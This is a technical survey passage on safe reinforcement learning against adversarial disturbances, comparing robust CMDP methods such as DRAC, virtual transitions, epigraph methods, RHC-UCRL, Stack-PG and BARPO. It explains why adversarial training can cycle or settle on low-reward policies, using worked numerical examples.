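Another formulation adds an opponent to the environment. The next state is s′ = f(s, a, ā) plus random noise, where a is the car's action and ā is the opponent's, such as a gust or another driver's move. *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* gives the example of merging into a busy lane, where other drivers may respond to an aggressive merge by blocking it or to a hesitant one by closing the gap. The paper argues that a fixed set of models cannot represent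 such reactions.

The paper's setup is closer to a robust CMDP than that suggests. In a robust CMDP, the worst model already depends on the policy. In the paper, the opponent chooses ā based only on the current state and the agent acts deterministically, so choosing ā in a state amounts to choosing a transition model for that state. In practice, the designer of a robust CMDP must specify a distance from a nominal model, while the paper's setup requires a list of things the opponent can do.

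### Safety against an opponent at every step

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness*, combine an opponent with a stricter kind of limit. Instead of bounding the expected total cost, they require a safety margin h(s) to stay at or above zero in every state the agent visits. For the car, h could be the distance between its wheels and the line. The value of a state is the smallest margin that will ever occur if the car drives as safely as possible and the opponent does as much harm as possible:

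> V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of min over ā of V(s′) }

The states with V(s) ≥ 0 form the robust invariant set, from which some policy can keep the agent safe forever, whatever the opponent does. From any other state, the opponent can eventually force a violation, even if the margin is positive now.

A follow-up paper, *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023), tests the idea on an object that moves along a line and must stay within 2 units of the centre. The controller can accelerate it by up to 1 in either direction, and the opponent by up to 0.5. If the object is moving towards the edge at speed 1 and the opponent does nothing, it can brake at a rate of 1 and stop within 1²/(2 × 1) = 0.5 units, so it is safe up to position 1.5. If the opponent pushes it towards the edge with full force, it slows at a rate of only 0.5 and needs 1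 unit to stop, so it is safe only up to position 1. Between 1 and 1.5, the opponent can therefore force it past the limit. The algorithm learned a set of states that are safe despite the opponent, and this set closely matched the exact one.

This safety game is zero-sum, because one player raises the smallest margin and the other lowers it. Reward doesn't enter into it, so an attack cannot help the learner by luring it into danger. On its own, however, the game produces a policy that stays as far from the line as it can and ignores progress. The dual-robustness method therefore trains two policies in alternation:

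1. The safety policy plays the margin game, and its values give the current estimate of the invariant set.
2. Inside that set, the task policy maximises reward against a second adversary that lowers reward. It may choose only actions that keep the agent in the set under the worst disturbance.
3. Outside the set, the task policy copies the safety policy to make the violation as small as possible.

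Li and colleagues prove that both policies converge to optimal ones when the environment is deterministic and has finitely many states and actions. The proof does not cover the eight neural networks in their practical algorithm, DRAC. One of these networks sets a separate multiplier λ for each state.

DRAC was tested on a cart balancing a pole, a racing car and a two-legged walker. Each task was run with no adversary, with a safety adversary and with a reward-lowering adversary. Only DRAC and SAC-RIS, a simpler version that leaves out the reward-lowering adversary, stayed safe throughout, and DRAC earned considerably more reward than SAC-RIS. SAC-Lagrangian was safe only when there was no adversary. The adversaries in these tests came from DRAC's own training, so the results do not show how well it would perform against adversaries it was not trained against.

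The follow-up paper reports that SAC-RIS had no violations after training on a cart-pole and a simulated quadrotor, but considerable violations during training. The paper therefore restricts training to simulators. Violations during training also led to the development of SAFER for perturbed observations.

### Shifting the recorded next state

Queeney and colleagues apply the adversary only after data collection. Their agent gathers trajectories in the unperturbed environment, and the learning algorithm then treats each step as if it had led to a worse state.

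They start from a set of models defined by optimal transport, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If each distribution is a pile of sand, with more sand over the likelier outcomes, the optimal transport cost is the least effort needed to reshape one pile into the other, where moving a unit of sand from ŝ′ to s′ takes effort d(ŝ′, s′). The set contains every model whose transport cost from p̂ is at most ε.

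A common alternative is to limit the KL divergence from p̂, but that fails for a deterministic simulator. If p̂ always puts the car exactly 20 cm from the line, a model that always puts it at 19 cm has infinite divergence from p̂, so the set contains only p̂. The optimal transport distance between the two models is 1 cm.

Searching over all models in such a set looks hopeless, but the paper's main theorem replaces the search with a much simpler one. Under mild technical conditions, the worst-case update for the cost critic becomes

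> Q_c(s, a) = c(s, a) + γ E[ V_c(g(ŝ′)) ], with ŝ′ drawn from p̂

The function g shifts each nominal next state ŝ′ to maximise the expected V_c(g(ŝ′)) while keeping the average size of the shift, E[d(ŝ′, g(ŝ′))], at or below ε. The learner needs only samples from p̂ and a rule for shifting them.

Suppose the car is equally likely to end the next step 30 cm or 20 cm from the line. Its predicted future cost is 0 at 30 cm, 2 at 20 cm and 10 at 10 cm, the only possible positions. The expected cost under p̂ is therefore 1. The adversary may shift the car by 5 cm on average, which is enough to move one of the two outcomes by 10 cm. Moving the 30 cm outcome to 20 cm raises the expected cost to 2, while moving the 20 cm outcome to 10 cm raises it to 5, so the worst model changes only the more dangerous outcome.

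The proof gives the adversary a penalty proportional to how far it shifts each outcome. With a penalty of 0.6 per centimetre, moving an outcome from 20 cm to 10 cm raises the cost by 8 and incurs a penalty of 6, so the adversary benefits. Moving from 30 cm to 20 cm raises the cost by 2 with a penalty of 6, and moving from 30 cm to 10 cm raises it by 10 with a penalty of 12, so the adversary makes neither move. Once the penalty rate is set, the adversary can decide about each outcome separately. The search over models and the search over shifts both lead to this same penalized problem, so they have the same answer.

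In practice, a small network δ chooses the shifts, written as a percentage change in each component of the state's movement:

> g(ŝ′) = s + (ŝ′ − s)(1 + δ)

If the car moved 10 cm towards the line and δ is 0.02, the imagined next state has it moving 10.2 cm. The experiments limit δ to about 2% on average and clip it at 4%. Training then goes as follows:

1. The current policy acts in the ordinary environment, and the learner stores the steps in a replay buffer.
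2. The learner draws a batch and updates two perturbation networks, one that lowers future reward and one that raises future cost.
3. It trains the reward critic on next states shifted by the first network, and the cost critic on next states shifted by the second.
4. It updates the policy using these two critics, as an ordinary safe learner would.

Transitions to the shifted next states are called *virtual transitions* because the agent never enters those states. Like SAFER, this method perturbs stored data, but it also constrains the cost under perturbation, which SAFER does not.

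The percentage form covers fewer perturbations than the theory allows. If the car did not move sideways during a step, multiplying its sideways movement by 1.02 still gives zero. The set therefore excludes a gust that starts a sideways slide, and a designer worried about gusts would need a different function d.

### Comparison with an acting adversary

Queeney and colleagues tested the method on five tasks with a simulated cart-pole, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, each step has a cost of 0 or 1, and the limit on the total cost is 100. They trained on one version of each robot, then tested while varying the length of the pole, the length of the walker's torso, or the density of the four-legged robot's torso between half and one and a half times its training value.

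The acting adversary in the comparison takes over the agent's action on a random 10% or 5% of training steps and tries to raise cost. All methods use the same base algorithm. Reward and cost are scaled so that ordinary safe training has a value of 1 for each.

| Training method | Share of tests within the cost limit | Reward | Cost | Extra need while gathering data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safe training | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 | none |
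| Virtual transitions | 87% | 1.06 | 0.34 | none |
| Acting adversary, 10% of steps | 88% | 0.95 | 0.28 | adversary |
| Acting adversary, 5% of steps | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 | adversary |
| Varied simulators | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 | adjustable simulator |
| Varied simulators, wrong property | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 | adjustable simulator |

The stronger acting adversary matches virtual transitions on safety, and the small differences in the table are not statistically significant. However, it is the only method that earns less reward than ordinary training. The weaker adversary avoids this loss of reward but is significantly less safe.

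The gap is clearer during training. On the four-legged robot, policies trained with the acting adversary had almost no cost when deployed, but accumulated the highest total cost of any method during training. Training with virtual transitions had the lowest total cost, because no adversary interfered and the critics made the policy cautious from early on.

Policies trained on varied simulators earned the most reward, but this method depends on knowing which property will change. When the trainer varied the wrong one, such as friction instead of torso length, the policy was hardly safer than an ordinary one.

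Virtual transitions also helped with a Lagrangian method as the base algorithm, raising the share of tests within the limit from 62% to 92%. These tests changed one physical property at a time, without a search for the most harmful environment, so the figures describe robustness to plausible changes. The two methods also differ in that one shifts the next state and the other replaces the action.

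### How a single adversary can hide a violation

Virtual transitions use separate perturbations for reward and cost. A primal-dual learner could instead combine reward and cost into one objective, with cost weighted by the dual variable, and train a single adversary to minimise it, but that adversary can miss a constraint violation.

Suppose a policy faces two possible perturbations, x and y. Safety is now a score, where higher is safer and the policy needs at least 3. The policy earns a reward of 0 and a safety score of 6 under x, and a reward of 10 and a safety score of 2 under y. It is unsafe because its score under y is below 3. The table shows what the adversary sees under two objectives.

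| Perturbation | Reward | Score | Reward + λ(score − 3), λ = 1 | Reward + λ(score − 3), λ = 3 | Reward − λ max(3 − score, 0), λ = 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0 | 6 | 3 | 9 | 0 |
| y | 10 | 2 | 9 | 7 | −1 |

At λ = 1, the adversary picks x, because 3 is less than 9. The learner then measures a score of 6, treats the policy as safer than required, and lowers λ. This gives reward even more weight, so the adversary keeps choosing x until λ reaches zero, and the violation under y never appears in the data.

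The two perturbations tie at λ = 2.5. If λ had started at 3, the adversary would have picked y, the learner would have observed the violation, and λ would have risen. For this fixed policy, whether the violation is detected during training depends only on the starting value of λ.

Using one adversary for reward and another for cost removes this error, but weighting cost by a multiplier λ may still fail. In an ordinary CMDP, the primal-dual method relies on *strong duality*, which means that the best achievable value is the same whether the policy or λ is chosen first. A suitable λ therefore leads to the best safe policy. The standard proof combines reward and cost into a single signal, r − λc, which works because both accrue along the same trajectories. In a robust CMDP, reward accrues under one worst-case model and cost under another, and both models change with the policy. Ganguly and colleagues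 report that strong duality can then fail, even if some policy keeps cost strictly below the limit.

Even with the right Lagrange multiplier, gradient training can get stuck, as Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) showed in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. In their example, which has only two models, changing the action improves the objective under one model and worsens the constraint under the other. At one policy the two gradients cancel, so training stops there although a much better policy exists. With γ = 0.99, the Lagrangian differs by at least 18 between the two policies, on a scale where the discounted total of one signal cannot exceed 100.

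### Epigraph methods and their faster successors

Kitamura and colleagues avoid adding the two gradients by turning the objective into a second constraint, known as the epigraph form. Write f(π) for the worst-case value of something to minimise, such as travel time, and h(π) for the worst-case cost minus κ. The problem becomes:

> find the smallest target y for which some policy π has max{ f(π) − y, h(π) } ≤ 0

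For a fixed y, the learner follows only the gradient of the larger of the two terms. If the car misses the target by more than it breaks the cost limit, it learns to go faster. Otherwise, it learns to drive more safely. An outer search then adjusts y by repeatedly halving the range. If the best travel time lies between 0 and 100 seconds, the search tries 50 first, then 25 if a policy meets both the target and the cost limit, or 75 if none does.

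The algorithm, EpiRC-PGS, found safe policies with good objective values in three kinds of randomly generated problems with five constraints each. The Lagrangian methods it was compared with failed to find a safe policy in some of them.

The paper also claimed the first guarantee of finding a nearly optimal policy in a robust CMDP, but an erratum withdraws it. The proof wrongly assumed that letting a minimiser mix its options never changes the value of a certain game. For example, suppose one player picks y = −1 or y = 1 to minimise xy, and the other replies with the x between −1 and 1 that maximises it. The result is 1, but it falls to 0 if the first player may also pick the mixture y = 0. Without this step, the inner search can stop at a policy that is only locally best, and the outer search may then misclassify an achievable target as impossible.

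A small fix will not fully restore the guarantee. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) proves that finding a nearly optimal policy in a robust CMDP is NP-hard, even for rectangular sets with finitely many models. Deciding whether any policy meets the limits is also NP-hard.

Ganguly and colleagues had meanwhile removed the outer search. Their method, RNPG, minimises

> max{ f(π)/λ, h(π) }

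with λ fixed at a large value. If f can be at most 100 and λ is 200, the first term never exceeds 0.5. Whenever the policy breaks the limit by more than that, the learner works on cost. Once the policy is comfortably within the limit, it works on the objective. On four small problems, RNPG took between about a half and a sixth of the time that EpiRC-PGS needed.

The paper claims that RNPG finds a safe and nearly optimal policy in a number of iterations proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the permitted loss in the objective. This guarantee assumes that the best safe policy stays below the cost limit by a known margin. The assumption seems strong given the earlier lemma on tempting policies, because an agent that can mix policies will normally incur cost right up to the limit.

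A second version of the guarantee does not need the known margin but allows a violation of up to ε. The paper states that its analysis applies whenever a program can calculate worst-case values, including for finite rectangular sets. This claim is hard to reconcile with the 2026 hardness result, which is a reason for caution about the guarantee but does not affect the measured speed.

These methods also search only among policies that choose actions based on the current state alone. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) shows that the best policy may also need information from earlier steps. In its counterexample, the right final action depends on how much the agent has already collected towards its constraint, which can't be determined from the current state. A policy without that information can still be safe, but it may collect less reward than the best safe policy.

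### The rectified penalty

*Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees* keeps a single adversary but changes the objective. Its algorithm, RHC-UCRL, penalises a shortfall in safety and gives no credit for a surplus:

> reward − λ max(b − score, 0)

Here b is the required score, and λ stays fixed. In the example with x and y, the penalty is zero under x and λ under y, so the adversary compares 0 with 10 − λ. It picks y once λ exceeds 10, as the last column of the table shows, and the policy then has to deal with the violation.

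Holding λ high in the ordinary λ-weighted objective would also expose y, but it would distort the policy. At λ = 11, raising a score from 6 to 7 would count as much as 11 units of reward, although a score of 3 is enough. Under the rectified penalty, policies that are safe against every perturbation are ranked by reward alone. WSAC, the method for fixed datasets described earlier, penalises cost in the same one-sided way.

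Small violations can still go undetected. If y gave a score of 2.6 instead of 2, the penalty at λ = 20 would be 8, leaving the adversary with 2, so it would choose x. In general, a violation goes undetected if it is smaller than the difference in reward divided by λ.

### Optimistic and pessimistic models

RHC-UCRL learns how the environment works by training several neural networks on data to predict the next state from the current state and both players' actions. Where their predictions differ, the algorithm lacks data, and it treats every prediction within a certain distance of the networks' average prediction as plausible. Uncertainty from a lack of data is separate from randomness in the environment itself, which more data will not reduce.

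Suppose the networks predict that the car will end up 20 cm from the line, give or take 5 cm. An optimistic model puts it at 25 cm and a pessimistic one at 15 cm. The algorithm chooses the car policy with the best worst-case result under the optimistic model, which encourages the car to try actions that might turn out well. It chooses the opponent's policy under the pessimistic model, which steers the opponent towards disturbances that might be very harmful. The algorithm then runs both policies for an episode in the real environment, and the new data narrow the range of predictions.

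Early in training, the policy may therefore be safe only under optimistic assumptions while a real opponent is attacking it. The paper describes the algorithm as deployable in safety-critical settings, but gathering data this way has the same drawback as using other adversaries that take actions.

Its guarantees concern two totals over T episodes. *Regret* adds up how much less worst-case reward each policy earns than the best safe policy. *Violation* adds up each episode's shortfall in safety, and a surplus in one episode cannot cancel a shortfall in another. The paper bounds regret by a quantity proportional to

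> (L_r + λL_u) × β^H × C^H × H^1.5 × √(TΓ)

H is the number of steps in an episode, β sets the width of the plausible range, and Γ measures how hard the environment is to learn. L_r and L_u limit how sharply reward and score change with the state and actions. The bound on violation has a similar form. If β and Γ grow slowly enough, both totals grow more slowly than T, so their averages per episode tend to zero.

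The factor C^H grows exponentially with episode length. C is at least 1 + L_f, where L_f limits how much a small change in the current state or actions can alter the next state. If L_f is 1, C is at least 2, and an episode of 200 steps multiplies the bound by at least 2²⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰. The bound is then too large to be useful for any realistic amount of training. The bound for RH-UCRL, the earlier algorithm without constraints, has the same exponential factor.

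Choosing λ also involves a trade-off that the printed bounds only partly show. The theorem sets λ = Tᵏ for some k between 0 and ½. A larger λ multiplies the regret bound, while a smaller one leaves more violation unpenalized in every episode. Ignoring other factors, regret grows like T^(½ + k) and violation like T^(1 − k). The best balance is k = ¼, where both grow like T^¾, so halving the average violation takes 16 times as many episodes.

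The bound on violation also covers less than its name, *robust violation*, suggests. Regret compares policies under their worst opponents, but violation is measured only against the opponent the algorithm actually played. If it played x in an episode, the recorded violation would be zero, even though y would have broken the limit.

The experiments used a cart-pole and a pendulum, with an adversary that disturbed their velocities and, for the pendulum, its angle. On the cart-pole, RHC-UCRL approached a reward of 500 after about 4,000 episodes and kept its cost below the limit of 30. RH-UCRL earned slightly less and stayed above the limit from about episode 1,000. On the pendulum, RH-UCRL earned more reward but was unsafe throughout the evaluation. Since RH-UCRL ignores cost, these results show the penalty works, but not that it works better than other constrained methods. The researchers set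 λ by hand, at 30 for the cart-pole and 50 for the pendulum.

The RHC-UCRL paper claims to be the first, to its authors' knowledge, to study safety-constrained reinforcement learning under explicit adversarial dynamics. The two 2023 papers by Li and colleagues, which it doesn't cite, had already studied a policy that must stay safe against an opponent whose actions enter the transition function. A narrower claim, that the RHC-UCRL paper gives the first bounds on regret and violation in this setting, is compatible with that earlier work, which proved convergence and required safety at every state instead of limiting an expected total.

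## Why two-level training can be unstable

Robust safe training adjusts a policy, an adversary and, in primal-dual methods, a multiplier λ, and the target for each depends on the other two. The adversary's target is the most harmful false reading, which depends on how the policy steers. The policy learns from the perturbed trips, with λ setting how much each violation counts. λ then rises or falls depending on the safety cost of those same trips.

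Suppose the car stays within its cost limit under attack until the adversary finds a more harmful perturbation. λ rises and the policy moves away from the line. That perturbation then does little harm, and the adversary switches to others. Once λ is low again, the car drifts back towards the line, where the old perturbation works as well as before.

Training of this kind can fail by going round in circles. It can also settle down, but on a policy that earns very little.

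### Cycling in the smallest case

Let one player control a number x and try to lower the product xy, while another controls y and tries to raise it. The solution is x = y = 0, where neither player gains by moving alone. The slope of xy is y in the x direction and x in the y direction, so if both players take gradient steps of 0.1 at once, the updates are

> x ← x − 0.1y
>
> y ← y + 0.1x

Starting from (1, 0), the players move to (1, 0.1) and then to (0.99, 0.2). A step from (x, y) changes the squared distance from the solution to (x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)², which simplifies to 1.01(x² + y²). Every step therefore takes them further away, and after 100 steps they are 1.01⁵⁰ ≈ 1.64 times as far from the solution. They spiral outward, circling the solution about once every 63 steps. With a step size of 0.01 they drift more slowly, but 1,000 steps still increase the distance by 5%.

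The average position over the first lap is only about 0.06 from the solution, although no single position is closer than 1. This is little help to someone who has to deploy one policy, because averaging the weights of several neural networks does not generally average their behaviour.

The primal-dual method contains this game even without an adversary. Suppose that near the solution, each extra unit of cost raises the policy's reward by λ\* units. The penalised objective then equals a constant minus (λ − λ\*)(V_c − κ). The policy update lowers this product and the multiplier update raises it, so the excess cost V_c − κ corresponds to x and the error λ − λ\* corresponds to y. This is one source of the oscillation that primal-dual learners show in ordinary training, and an adversary adds another component that is updated at the same time.

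### Slower policies and stronger inner searches

If the players take turns, so that y is updated using the new x instead of the old one, they no longer spiral outwards. They still never reach the equilibrium, because they stay on a closed loop around it.

The players need some damping to converge. Suppose the second player maximises xy − cy²/2, which penalises large values of y. Each x then has a single best reply, y = x/c. If x moves in steps of size a, the players spiral inwards when c is larger than a, provided the steps are small. With c and both step sizes equal to 0.1, they circle forever. Cutting x's step to 0.01 makes them converge, but cutting y's step does not. The policy should therefore update more slowly than the adversary, so that the adversary can stay close to its best reply.

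Solving the inner problem completely at each step takes this approach further. It keeps y equal to x/c, so x moves towards zero. ADV-PPOL approximates this by running a fresh search of up to 200 updates for each false reading. The damping from the penalty is still essential, because without it the players keep circling even with three y steps for every x step.

A stronger inner search can also make the task impossible for the policy. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training* tested three adversary updates per policy update on a simulated car merging onto a highway, where the adversary controlled how aggressively another car drove. After about 20 iterations, the other car had learned to block the lane before the merging car arrived. The merging car could no longer succeed and learned only to hit the end of the ramp.

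### Following the gradient through the response

An ordinary policy update treats the adversary as fixed. The Stackelberg paper's method, Stack-PG, also takes account of how the adversary will respond. Let θ be the policy's parameters, ψ the adversary's, and F and G the objectives that the policy and the adversary maximise. The policy follows

> ∂F/∂θ + (∂²G/∂θ∂ψ) × (−∂²G/∂ψ² + ρI)⁻¹ × ∂F/∂ψ

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The middle two factors estimate how the adversary's best reply changes when the policy changes, and the last measures how much that change affects the policy's objective. I is the identity matrix, and ρ is a small positive number that keeps the inverse well defined.

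In the xy game, the second derivative of G with respect to y is zero, so the formula needs ρ to work at all. The update for x becomes

> x ← x − 0.1(y + x/ρ)

At ρ = 1, the extra term damps the motion, and after 100 steps from (1, 0) the players are at about a hundredth of their starting distance. At ρ = 10 they circle, and above 10 they spiral outwards again. The paper notes more generally that a large ρ turns the method back into the ordinary policy gradient.

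The paper also changes what the adversary wants. An extra agent, the oracle, trains in each perturbed environment to estimate the best return anyone could earn there. The adversary then maximises

> −w × (the policy's return) + (1 − w) × (the oracle's return)

At w = 1 this is the usual worst case. At w = 0.5 the adversary searches for environments where the policy does much worse than it could, so blocking the lane no longer helps the adversary, because the oracle fails too. With w = 0.5, the merging car learned to cross the middle lane straight into the far lane, and it handled drivers of varying aggressiveness much better.

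In a second task, the adversary delayed a lunar lander's commands by up to ten steps. Weights w of 0.4 and 0.5 gave the most robust policies, while 0.6 and 1 made the lander overcautious. With w fixed at 0.5, Stack-PG trained more steadily and varied less between runs than training with one or three adversary updates per policy update, so its gradient helped independently of the softer objective. The drawback of Stack-PG is that it uses a matrix of second derivatives with on the order of n² entries for n parameters.

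*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) reports similar instability when several agents learn together. It suggests that updating all the agents at once is already unstable, and that the rough objective created by the adversary makes this much worse. It uses a Stackelberg gradient to smooth training.

The response term matters more in safe reinforcement learning than in a zero-sum game. In a zero-sum game, the term vanishes once the adversary has found its best reply, because a small change in that reply has no first-order effect on either player. When a maximum-cost adversary has found its best reply, a small change in the false reading leaves cost almost unchanged but may still alter reward. ADV-PPOL omits this effect because it treats the false readings as fixed when it updates the policy.

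### What convergence theory assumes

Differentiating through the adversary's reply only makes sense if the reply changes smoothly with the policy. Suppose misreporting the car's position by 10 cm to the left is as harmful as misreporting it by 10 cm to the right. A tiny change in the policy can then flip the worst reading from one to the other, so the reply has no derivative at that point.

Saxena and Aggarwal (2026), in *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, address this difficulty in a related problem, where the outer level chooses the reward and constraint of an inner CMDP. For example, a designer might adjust a reward function until the safe policy trained on it behaves as intended. The best inner policy may not be unique and may jump when the outer variable changes, so they replace it with the policy that a fixed, randomised training algorithm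 returns. The outer objective is the expected result of running that algorithm.

To differentiate this expectation, they replace every reward and constraint signal in training with a random one that has the same mean but takes only two values. For example, if signals lie between −1 and 1, a signal of 0.5 becomes 2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. The outer variable now affects training only through these probabilities, so a standard identity gives an unbiased gradient from their derivatives, without the need to differentiate through the training run.

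The proof assumes that the signals are bounded and smooth, and that for every setting of the outer variable, some policy satisfies the constraint by at least a fixed margin. Reaching accuracy ε at both levels requires a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁸, ignoring logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about 256 times as many samples. The outer variable reaches an approximately stationary point, which may not be optimal.

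*Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves convergence for the current policies rather than their average. In the problem it studies, a firm with limited stock decides what to offer each customer, and an adversary chooses which type of customer arrives next. The adversary takes several steps for each step of the firm's policy. Both players receive a bonus for acting randomly, which makes the equilibrium unique, much as the penalty on y gave each x a single best reply. The policies approach the equilibrium geometrically, down to an error floor. On small problems, the learned policies earned 99.9% of the best achievable worst-case revenue.

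The theorem covers policies stored as tables, in a zero-sum game where the firm sees the customer's type before acting. Wang and colleagues rely on the firm seeing the type first, because its update then does not depend on how likely each type was. But a car with a false reading has to act without knowing the true state. Neither theorem covers a neural network trained under a cost limit against false observations. In a robust CMDP, the failure of strong duality can also leave λ without a correct value to converge to.

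### Convergence to a poor policy

*On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) studies training that converges, but to a policy with low reward. It starts from a result that suggests the low reward should be avoidable. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best ordinary policy is also the best robust policy if the adversary can only show readings that call for the same action as the true state, because the policy then acts the same way with or without the attack.

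That condition is plausible when there are a few distinct actions, as the proof assumes, and the paper argues that exceptions are negligible in complex tasks. It is less plausible for steering, where true distances of 30 cm and 40 cm require slightly different angles. The same ambiguity arises in SAFER when training pairs one reading with two targets.

Even where the condition holds, gradient training may not find the best policy, because it stops at a stationary policy, one from which no small change appears to raise return. The strongest adversary creates more stationary policies because it sharply lowers the return of fragile policies but hardly changes that of robust ones. If every route from a mediocre robust policy to a better one passes through fragile policies, the adversary makes return drop along every route, and gradient training does not reach the better policy.

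The convergence theorem in Li, Lv and colleagues promises only a stationary policy. After K updates,

> average expected squared gradient ≤ 4σ√(ΔL/K) + 2M²δ/μ

Here σ measures the noise in the gradient estimates, and Δ is the gap between the best attainable return under attack and the initial return. L bounds how sharply the gradient changes with the policy, and M bounds how sharply it changes with the perturbation. Quadrupling K halves the first term. The second term shrinks only if the adversary improves, because δ measures how far the inner search stops from an exact solution.

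The last constant, μ, comes from an assumption of local strong convexity. At each recorded step, the assumption applies to the product of the estimated future return and the log-probability of the recorded action. As the false reading varies across the perturbation set, this product must curve upward with a curvature of at least μ, so that the adversary has only one minimum to find.

The assumption fails in some simple cases, such as a car that steers in proportion to its reading, plus noise of a fixed size. The log-probability of a recorded steering angle is highest at the reading that best explains it and falls off on both sides. If the estimated return is positive, the function is a hill instead of a bowl, and its lowest points are at the edges of the perturbation set. The paper says that its assumptions may not hold strictly for deep networks and that the convergence proof is not its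 main contribution.

### A trap with two states

The same paper gives an example small enough to check by hand. An agent moves between a poor state and a good one and has two actions, which we can call *invest* and *wait*. The discount factor is 0.9.

| State | Action | Reward | Chance that the next state is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | invest | −0.45 | 30% |
| Poor | wait | −0.10 | 1% |
| Good | invest | 0.50 | 80% |
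| Good | wait | 0.50 | 1% |

The agent is equally likely to start in either state. Always investing is best, with a return of 1.03, compared with −0.65 for always waiting. The adversary may report either state as the other, but this never changes the best action, so the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one.

Now suppose that training starts with a policy of always waiting. Without an adversary, the agent can raise its return to −0.62 by investing 10% of the time when the state is good. With an adversary, the same change lowers the return to −0.82, because the adversary swaps the two readings and the agent invests 10% of the time when the state is poor and never when it is good.

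The agent can make the readings irrelevant by investing equally often in both states, but investing 10% of the time gives a return of −0.78. The return falls to about −0.93 at 30% and recovers to −0.65, the return from always waiting, only at a little over 60%. Every small change from always waiting therefore lowers the return under attack, so gradient training stays there. In the paper's example, about a third of starting policies end up at a poor stationary policy.

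### Results on simulated robots

Li, Lv and colleagues then trained simulated walking robots with PPO, with and without the adversary. On HalfCheetah, adversarial training reduced return without attacks from 5,048 to 1,412, but raised the lowest average return under six attacks from −213 to 1,079. On Humanoid, a harder task, return without attacks was 5,227 after ordinary training and only 551 after adversarial training. These tasks have no cost constraint.

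The proposed remedy, BARPO, keeps the two levels but replaces the inner problem. Its adversary chooses the reading that changes the policy's action distribution most, as the MAD attack does. The strongest adversary causes the lowest return by definition, so the valleys under any other adversary can be no deeper. The implementation gathers trips without attacks, then trains the policy to favour actions that turned out well, at both the true and the false readings, with a weight balancing the two.

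The table lists natural return first, then the lowest average return under the six attacks. Each method had 17 training runs per task, and the figures come from a median policy.

| Task | Ordinary PPO | Strongest adversary | BARPO, false readings only | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,675 / 1,037 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,287 / 3,473 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
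| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 3,619 / 3,337 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 3,647 / 2,659 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Policies trained against the strongest adversary did worse under attack than BARPO's in all four tasks, so better robust policies existed and training failed to find them. If this training had only traded reward for robustness, its policies should have done best under attack. The result supports the explanation based on poor stationary policies but doesn't prove it. Some of the policies may have been weak because the training adversary was only a gradient search.

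Adding the ordinary objective to training with the strongest adversary does not solve the problem. On HalfCheetah, it restored natural return to 4,997 but left the lowest attacked return at about 1,085. Using the MAD-like reading only to penalise changes in the policy's output, as the original SA-PPOL does, gave a natural return of 4,780 and a lowest attacked return of 1,443.

BARPO still involves a trade-off between natural return and return under attack, which depends on the weight given to the false readings. On HalfCheetah, a weight of 0.1 gave a natural return of 5,133 and a lowest attacked return of 749, while a weight of 1 gave 3,843 and 3,436. Performance under attack also varied a lot between episodes. The HalfCheetah figure of 3,181 in the table has a standard deviation of 1,593.

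The two-state example shows how BARPO's adversary can remove a trap. Suppose the agent moves from always waiting to investing 10% of the time in the poor state only. The strongest adversary would leave the readings alone, because the return is already down to −0.82. BARPO's adversary swaps them, since this changes the agent's actions most, and the agent then invests in the good state instead. Its return rises to −0.62, so training on the false readings moves away from always waiting. However, this can hide the fact that the new policy does worse than always waiting when nobody attacks it.

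### Attacks that leave some reward within reach

*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) varies the strength of the attack from state to state. One example is an agent crossing a narrow bridge. In an open field, the adversary can hide nearly everything from the agent without lasting harm, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing impossible. The agent should learn to take another route if there is one; otherwise, the attack on the bridge has to be weak enough for the agent to learn to cross.

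The rule limits how much an attack may reduce the achievable return. For each state and action, it compares the best achievable return without an attack to the best achievable return under the strongest attack. Under any permitted attack, a policy adapted to that attack must be able to earn the lower return plus at least a share α of the difference. If the two returns are 100 and 20 and α is 0.3, the policy must be able to earn at least 20 + 0.3 × 80 = 44.

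The choice of α affects which risks the agent learns to avoid. Suppose a short road offers 100 without an attack and 20 under the strongest attack, while a longer road offers 90 and 60. If the attacks take away as much as the rule allows, then at α = 0.5 the short road is worth 60 and the long road 75, so the agent takes the long road. At α = 0.9 they are worth 92 and 87, so it takes the short road. In general, as long as the attacks stay close to the rule's limit, the agent switches to the safer option when the gain in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the loss in normal conditions.

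The size of the perturbation set also matters. If it is so large that the strongest attack reduces the return on both roads to zero, the short road scores 100α and the other 90α, so the short road is better at every α above zero. The agent may still learn to recover from disturbances on the short road, but it has no reason to avoid that road.

With neural networks, the method separates an attack's direction from its size. A critic predicts the return for each possible size, and the program uses these predictions to choose the size in each state. At intermediate values of α, the trained policies withstood a wide range of attack sizes without losing performance when there was no attack. They did better than policies trained with a fixed size or with sizes drawn at random.

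### Weaker adversaries and a cost limit

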